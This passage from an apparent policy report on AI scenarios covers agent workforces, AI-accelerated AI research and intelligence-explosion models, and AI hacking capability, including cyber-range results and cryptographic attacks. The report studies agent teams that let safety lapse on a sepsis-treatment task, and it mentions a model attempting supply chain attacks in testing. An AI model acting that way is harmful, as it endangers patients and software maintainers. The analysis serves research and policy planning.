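All four results are probably too high, because Google counts the tokens its models process, which likely includes input as well as the text they generate. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* criticises such totals for measuring computing effort rather than useful work. The totals are better evidence of growth. Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* put the same customer traffic at 7 billion tokens a minute, which means the traffic grew more than fourfold in a year.

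The number of copies a company can run could grow very quickly if the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Spending on computing is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a company spent a constant share of its computing budget on running AI at one fixed level of ability, it could run roughly 40 to 50 times as many copies each year as the year before. In practice, companies move to newer models that need more computing, and they may run into limits on chips and power. Scenario writers who mention "a million agents" should therefore specify which model the agents are copies of.

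### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI used a large group of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. That is at most about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours, because some agents joined part-way through, when OpenAI moved them from other problems.

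The agents generated about 130 billion tokens, an average of roughly 2,500 per agent per minute. That is five times Steinhardt's human rate, which is the speed he expected in 2030. Measured in tokens instead of hours, the same project amounts to between 65 and about 2,200 working years, depending on which conversion in the table is used.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour.

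Agent-hours measure running time and are a poor guide to how much the agents achieved. In the same effort, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related famous open problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That was about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total.

Agent-hours differ from human hours partly because copies of a model have the same blind spots. Repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail, so 10,000 copies with the same instructions are more like one person trying again and again than like 10,000 people. OpenAI countered this by giving groups different versions of the problem and encouraging them to try different approaches. Many of the hours presumably went into approaches that failed.

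Some work also has to be done in sequence. If 50 hours of a 1,000-hour project have to happen one after another, copies working at human speed can't finish it in less than 50 hours, however many there are, but faster copies can. A scenario therefore needs separate figures for speed and number of copies, even though a fixed supply of chips provides the same total labour either way.

Many projects also have to wait for something outside the computer, such as a laboratory result or a customer's reply. Steinhardt expected digital workers to have the most effect where they have the right skills, can get data quickly and can either split the work into reliable pieces or check it automatically. Mathematics was his clearest example. An hour of an agent's work could be worth much less in sales or hospital management.

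### How teams of agents fail

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed the project and eight wrote the code. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

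The teams accepted far more. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on a different task.

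Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when everyone in a crowd assumes that somebody else will call an ambulance. Each agent looked after its own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of the missed cases, and they were less likely to fix those they did find. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be a little high, because the model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The connection between these behaviours and the gap was much weaker in the news task.

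Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The experiments covered only Claude models and small teams, and the software tasks forced a choice between safety and money, so the percentages do not apply to 10,000 agents doing ordinary work. Still, a scenario in which an agency replaces a department with a thousand agents should at least specify who checks the combined result.

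### Continual learning and its substitutes

The discussion so far assumes that each copy is as good on its first day as on its hundredth. To improve with practice as people do, an agent has to recognise what is worth remembering, store it in a way that changes what it does later, and keep its older skills. An OECD planning note (2025) proposed continual learning as one of three dimensions of capability for its scenarios, alongside performance on specific tasks and the range of tasks.

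Current agents rely on substitutes for learning on the job. The simplest is a long context window, which lets a model consider a large amount of text at once. Hobbs and colleagues note that some windows hold as much as eight average novels. That is roughly a million tokens, which an agent writing at the pace of the Navier–Stokes project would fill in about seven hours. Once the window is full or the session ends, the agent loses what was in it. Even before then, models tend to give more weight to recent or prominent passages and can overlook the relevant one.

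Agents can also save notes in a database and look them up later. An agent in an accounts department might record that a supplier often sends the same invoice twice. The note helps only if the agent looks it up when the next invoice arrives. Notes work better for facts than for skills, much as reading a driving manual does not make somebody a good driver.

Developers can change the model itself by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by making small edits to correct particular facts. These edits can change other behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Full retraining absorbs new information most thoroughly but is slow and expensive. People usually start and direct these processes, so the agent in the accounts department cannot decide on its own to improve at spotting duplicate invoices.

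The gap between retraining and learning on the job is narrowing. OpenAI began training its internal model on 28 August 2026 and was still training it when the Navier–Stokes project began four days later. During the project, OpenAI switched the agents to a better version when one became available. A workforce of agents can therefore improve in the middle of a job. But OpenAI does not report that the new version had learned from the agents' own work, as continual learning would require. Methods for updating a model's parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from experience after release are still at the research stage, although AI 2027 assumes an agent that trains almost continuously.

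Continual learning would also make safety testing harder. A model that keeps learning after release could pass its tests in January and act differently by June, and two copies with different customers could come to behave differently from each other. Testers would have to study how a model changes with experience as well as how it behaves at release.

### How copies could share what one has learned

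Copies of a model have identical parameters, so they could share what they learn directly, whereas a person has to teach others one conversation or book at a time. Steinhardt describes a method, which he credits to Geoffrey Hinton, in which each copy works out how its parameters should change based on its experience. A central server then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy. A million copies working at human speed would gather a million days of experience every day, which he rounds to 2,500 years.

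He thought a chatbot might need about 250 million daily users to gather that much experience. Rijo reports that Google's Gemini app now has more than a billion monthly users, so it probably gathers enough. But companies do not yet update their models after every conversation.

The copies would learn much less from 2,500 years of experience than the figure suggests. A million calls about forgotten passwords teach little more than the first thousand. Extra copies do not speed up slow feedback either. If it takes a year to find out whether a hiring decision was good, a million copies still have to wait a year. Privacy is another obstacle, since a law firm will not want its agents' experience to improve its rivals' agents. Averaging could also spread a bad habit to every copy if a criminal teaches it to one.

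Sharing in writing is less powerful but already works. During the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others, including the group that found the proof. This also takes little compute. If 10,000 agents each read a 5,000-token summary, they read 50 million tokens in total, about 0.04% of what the project generated. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a mathematician or an agent can write down a partial result completely, whereas it is much harder to write down how to tell that a client is about to leave.

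### The "Forgetful AI" variant

In Hobbs and colleagues' Progress Continues scenario, the agents of 2030 approximate continual learning reasonably well with very large context windows, databases of key facts and automated retraining. In a variant called "Forgetful AI", these substitutes are not good enough, and agents struggle to find what they need in their context windows and databases. They can still carry out tasks with many steps and produce useful creative work, but they tend to fail when a task requires them to learn and retain something that was not in their training data.

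The OECD scores capabilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the variant, the hypothetical scores for learning and memory and for problem solving both fall from the main scenario's 4 to 3. Social interaction falls from 3 to 2, because agents that forget people cannot maintain working relationships. The other six scores stay the same. A scenario writer should probably shorten the time horizon too, because the main scenario has agents completing month-long software projects, which require a good deal of learning along the way.

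In the labour calculation, an agent that forgets what it learns on the job is slower relative to people who improve with practice. Suppose a new insurance clerk takes 60 minutes to handle a claim and an experienced one takes 30. An agent that always takes 40 minutes does the work of one and a half new clerks but only three quarters of the work of an experienced one. An insurer that replaced its trainees with such agents might have nobody to take over when its experienced staff retire.

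Forgetting would matter much less in mathematics and some kinds of programming, where workers can write down most of what they learn and a project may take only days. The Navier–Stokes agents did not need years of job experience. Agents that forget could therefore transform these fields while making slow progress in fields such as procurement, where a buyer builds up knowledge of suppliers over years. They would also be easier to regulate, because the model in use a year after release would still be the one inspectors tested.

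## Coding skill and the automation of AI research

An AI agent that gets better at programming might help improve the next AI model, because AI research consists largely of writing programs, running them on many chips and studying the results. Getting better at handling insurance claims would not have this effect. If programming agents help enough, each generation arrives sooner than the last and AI takes off, meaning that its progress accelerates sharply, which many authors call an intelligence explosion. If the agents help only a little, they are still a valuable product, but progress continues at roughly its old pace. Much of the difference between fast and slow scenarios for 2030 comes from how much programming agents speed up research in each.

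### From an idea to a new model

A researcher has an idea, such as a different way to choose training examples. Somebody writes the code, tries the idea on a small model, interprets the result and decides whether to run a larger test. The changes that pass testing go into the next big training run, and the resulting model can help with the next round of ideas.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude also reviews proposed changes, and the company calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. But in March 2026 METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in a standard benchmark.

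Agents are also very good at running experiments once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by a factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4.

Choosing what to try is harder. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

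Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The result shows that newer models do better than older ones, but not that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had erred. For now, people decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

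### Ten times faster coding, twice the research

Suppose coding takes up 60% of research time and agents make it ten times faster. The other 40% takes as long as before, and the coding shrinks to 6%, so research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. A larger speedup requires agents to help with the rest of the work. If they also halved the time spent on everything else, research would go 3.8 times as fast.

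The gain shrinks further because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this rule, 2.2 times the labour with the same chips speeds up research by about 1.5 times. Better algorithms are only part of AI progress, since companies also train on more chips each year. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. At 60%, a tenfold improvement in coding would make overall AI progress 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3 times as fast.

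This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but the mix changes when code takes little effort to produce. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa points out that this increase would be impossible if code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions. In that case, a researcher who spent half the day coding could at most double the amount of code, however fast the agents were. If the proportions can change, a standard economic formula gives the researcher a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

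Kwa's own central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because agents probably help most with the code that matters least. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. Correcting for this with a rough figure from an earlier METR trial lowers the estimate to about 2. The analysis counts only agents' help with code, and Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

### The growth condition

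Whether progress accelerates depends on a race between two effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Economists write this as

A′ = A^(1−b) × L^k

where A is the level of AI technology, A′ is how fast it is improving and L is the amount of research labour. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k measures how much extra labour helps. If agents do the research, L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

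A′/A = constant × A^(k−b)

As AI improves, the growth rate rises if k/b is greater than 1 and falls if it is below 1. At exactly 1, progress is a steady exponential. The table shows what this means when b is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| k/b | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% longer | 9.4 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 6.7 years |
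| 1.0 | the same | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 2.8 years |

Growth can be fast even if it eventually fades. With a ratio of 0.8, AI technology becomes 32 times better in under seven years, which would be enough to cause most of the policy problems in a "rapid" scenario. With a ratio above 1, the formula eventually goes to infinity, like the OECD's accelerating projection, so only the first few doublings mean much.

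In principle, the ratio can be estimated from the past. When people did all the research and their number grew at a steady rate, the formula implies that technology would settle into growing at k/b times that rate. If algorithms improved by 30% a year while the number of researchers grew by 20%, the ratio would be about 1.5. But the supply of chips for experiments was also growing, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from that.

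The review article *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that productivity gains from automating AI research and development have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

The ratio may also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two kinds of feedback. Better algorithms affect how easy it is to find the next ones, and they make agents better at research. A shortage of human labour, data or chips can weaken the second kind, so progress could speed up for a year or two and then slow down.

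In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets a given number of chips do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. That share is especially important because it limits how much research can speed up. In the coding example, people do the other 40% of the work at their old speed, so research can go at most 2.5 times as fast, however fast coding becomes. If the human share fell to 20%, the limit would be five times. A scenario writer who wants a sustained take-off has to explain how that share keeps falling.

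### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

Chips may be the tighter limit. A company can copy its agents, but all the copies have to share the machines that test their ideas, so progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour is a good substitute for computing power, so a take-off could go ahead without many more chips. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, and extra agents would mostly wait for machines to become free. Whitfill and Wu also warn that they had little data, especially on research computing and wages.

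The disagreement is about whether researchers can rely on small models to test ideas. If an idea that helps a small model nearly always helps a large one, they can keep testing on small models, and the cost of an experiment stays flat. If many ideas work only at full size, each test gets more expensive as training runs grow. The review article finds that software improvements alone could not set off an intelligence explosion in this second case, and that nobody knows which case is true. The Claude agents had success with supervising models, but their method worked less well on full-size models, which is a small piece of evidence for the second case.

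Greenblatt's rule lies between these extremes. With the same number of chips, ten times the labour would make research about 3.5 times as fast. The limit still matters for the growth condition, because a ratio that is 1.5 when chips for experiments grow in step with labour would drop to about 0.8 if the number of chips stayed fixed. Automating chip design and manufacture might help. The review cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite the bottlenecks. This route would be slower at first because new chip factories take years to build.

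### The trials with software developers

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on programmers is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. AI made them about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

In February 2026 METR called the data from a follow-up study unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not accurately time people who ran several agents at once. METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

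The 2025 result should not be used in a scenario as an estimate of how agents affect programmers today, but it is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed.

A newer study design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on top of whatever help Opus 4.6 gave. But this was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, and participants didn't have to decide which task to work on.

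### Anthropic's own measures

In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median for Opus 4.6 a month earlier was two times. Greenblatt thought the true gain with Mythos was about 1.6 times, and Anthropic expected its poll results to be somewhat too high.

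Polls like this have problems besides people misjudging their own speed. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and said the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. In its own 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produce, which can differ a lot. If an engineer makes a chart of a project in ten minutes instead of a day, but might never have made it by hand, the gain in value may be much smaller than the gain in speed.

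Anthropic also estimates how much AI speeds up its progress overall. In April 2026 it said the effect was "well short" of a doubling. In the public version of an August document, it said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

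### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from a METR study published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

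The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

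METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, though. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public figures also mostly concern tasks with clear answers.

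If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has added about 0.7 times the old pace. Faster coding can't easily explain that much, since in the earlier calculation making coding ten times faster added 0.3, and making it instantaneous would add only 0.4. Agents may be speeding up a lot of work besides coding, or the estimate may be too high.

A third possibility is that Anthropic ran more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for testing ideas. METR had ruled out only the chips for the final training run as an explanation. Accounting for the chips used in experiments cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under Greenblatt's rule, for example, tripling both labour and chips for experiments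 makes research three times as fast, but tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast. One could also credit the agents with the extra chips, since the agents made those chips worth buying. But in a scenario where chips run short, research would get only the smaller speedup.

### The argument for a rapid take-off

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling in the pace of AI progress to the increase in research labour it would require. AI mainly speeds up the search for better algorithms, which are only one source of progress, so that search must be going 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally to the search, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the required increase to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic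 staff informally report an increase of about 12 times.

If that is right, researchers now do ten days of work in one, and the next models should speed them up further. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She does not rely on the exact number, and the staff reports deserve as much suspicion as other self-reports. Under Greenblatt's rule, a doubling takes only 3.5 times the labour. The rule leaves out training compute and the fact that easy ideas run out faster.

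The argument doesn't require agents to have brilliant ideas. Anthropic observes that major conceptual advances in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work. Computing power is also growing. Kwa calculates that if it rises eightfold in two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive, AI research will go about five times as fast.

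Recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that the measured pace is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed its analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

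### The argument for a slow one

On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

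A doubled pace does not by itself show that k/b is above 1, which is probably the best reason to expect a slow take-off. When agents take over part of the research, they raise its speed once. In the coding example, research speeds up to 2.2 times its old pace and stays there until agents learn to do another part of the work. Anthropic's record since October 2025 fits a one-off jump about as well as it fits the start of an explosion, because a single year of data cannot distinguish them.

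Cotra's own reasoning partly supports this view. Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI must keep increasing to hold progress at twice its former speed. If agents stop getting better at the remaining tasks, progress will slow again. Those tasks include choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. They have the weakest evidence of progress and the slowest feedback, and extra copies of an agent cannot speed up that feedback.

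Erdil expects a slow take-off, but his one-in-five chance within about two years is still far too high for a government to leave a rapid take-off out of its scenarios. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

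## Hacking skill and unsupervised action on the internet

An agent that can write and debug a large program can also find mistakes in other people's programs. Security teams want this skill as much as criminals do. If agents hack better than people, the internet could become safer or more dangerous, depending partly on who has the agents and how quickly everyone else repairs their systems.

### What a scenario has to specify

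A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its owner never intended, such as read another customer's records. Finding a vulnerability is a separate skill from building an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. A full intrusion often takes several exploits and a way to move through the victim's network unnoticed. An agent that is superb at finding vulnerabilities may be mediocre at moving through a network undetected.

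The cost of an attack determines which targets are worth attacking. If a break-in takes $100,000 worth of expert time, criminals will save it for targets like banks, but at $1,000 even a dental practice is worth attacking. Speed also matters, because a faster attack leaves defenders less time to notice the intrusion and shut it down.

Access to the strongest models and the repair of software flaws depend more on people than on agents. Companies decide which customers get the models. When somebody reports a flaw, the software's maintainers have to confirm it and write a fix, called a patch, and then every user has to install it. A hospital might put that off for months because it can't switch off its scanners.

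### Tests on practice targets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to the UK government, the models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. By spring 2026 the best models did better than that on expert-level tasks, with average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

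AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports time horizons for cyber tasks, at 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so at 4.7 months per doubling, an eight-hour horizon was about 23 months away. Mythos Preview came out roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to show its limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what the agents can do.

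AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent started with a foothold inside. Agents can therefore complete a long attack, but these tests are weak evidence of how they would do against a security team.

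AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so an attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $800 and $4,000. With six successes in ten attempts, each success would cost at most about $6,700.

### The first model at OpenAI's "Critical" level

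GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is the first model to reach the Critical cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the agents but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

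The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The last three rows are from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse a program without its source code (up to four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Break software of the kind used to confine programs | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
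| Attack real software and devices with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra also did this at roughly a third of Sol's cost per success, if both models have the same price per token. But it hardly improved at evasion, which would matter a great deal in a monitored network.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser result. The difference may be due to effort, since OpenAI let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents for many hours. A scenario should therefore state the attacker's resources as well as the agent's skill.

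Some high benchmark scores overstate hacking skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the test supplies known flaws and their patches. Astra may also have seen some of these flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled.

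### A head start of a few months

AI companies try to give defenders the strongest tools first. Organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos, while anyone can use Claude Fable, the safeguarded version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable lets all users look for flaws in source code but blocks riskier work. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers, then to more defenders.

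Open-weight models limit how long this advantage lasts. Anyone can download their parameters and remove the safeguards, and no company can cut off a criminal running a private copy. On 70 narrow tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder puts the current gap at four to seven months across AISI's tests. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, an attacker with an open model can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best models can.

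Defenders can keep up with attackers if they fix flaws faster than hacking tools spread. Suppose a software company uses a restricted model to find 1,000 flaws in its products and fixes 100 a month. If an equally skilled open-weight model comes out after five months, attackers can start looking for the 500 flaws that remain. The company would fix all 1,000 in time if it worked twice as fast, or if the open-weight model came out five months later.

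Some attackers don't have to wait for access to a frontier model, because a state may have its own and a thief may steal one. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

### More flaws found than fixed

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It cites the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but at that rate the number exploited rises from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The 2026 number may grow further, because attackers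 have had little time to use the most recent flaws.

Repair is much further behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, so only about 4% had a confirmed fix. Some reports were probably recent, though, and the ledger may be missing some repairs.

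Agents can write patches too, as Astra did for the flaws it found during OpenAI's tests. But somebody still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else, because METR found that code that passes automatic tests often doesn't satisfy maintainers. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Astra's ExploitBench score suggests that agents are already very good at working backwards from a patch to an attack, so users who install updates late are in more danger than before.

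### Weaknesses in encryption

Broken encryption takes longer to repair than a flawed program. RSA, one of the most common encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020, and it was broken twice in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, an older size. These results do not put the common 2,048-bit keys within reach, because each extra bit makes factoring harder.

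Agents have also found new mathematical attacks on cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that tests of unreleased models at each company had independently exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies are withholding their methods and now plan to move their own systems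 to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

A weak cipher may have to be replaced in millions of programs and devices, whereas a browser flaw needs only one patch. Keeping the weakness secret gives defenders time only until someone else discovers it, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who in July called this the perfect moment for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones before relying on them. A scenario should allow more time for repairing encryption than for repairing ordinary software, probably years.

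### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

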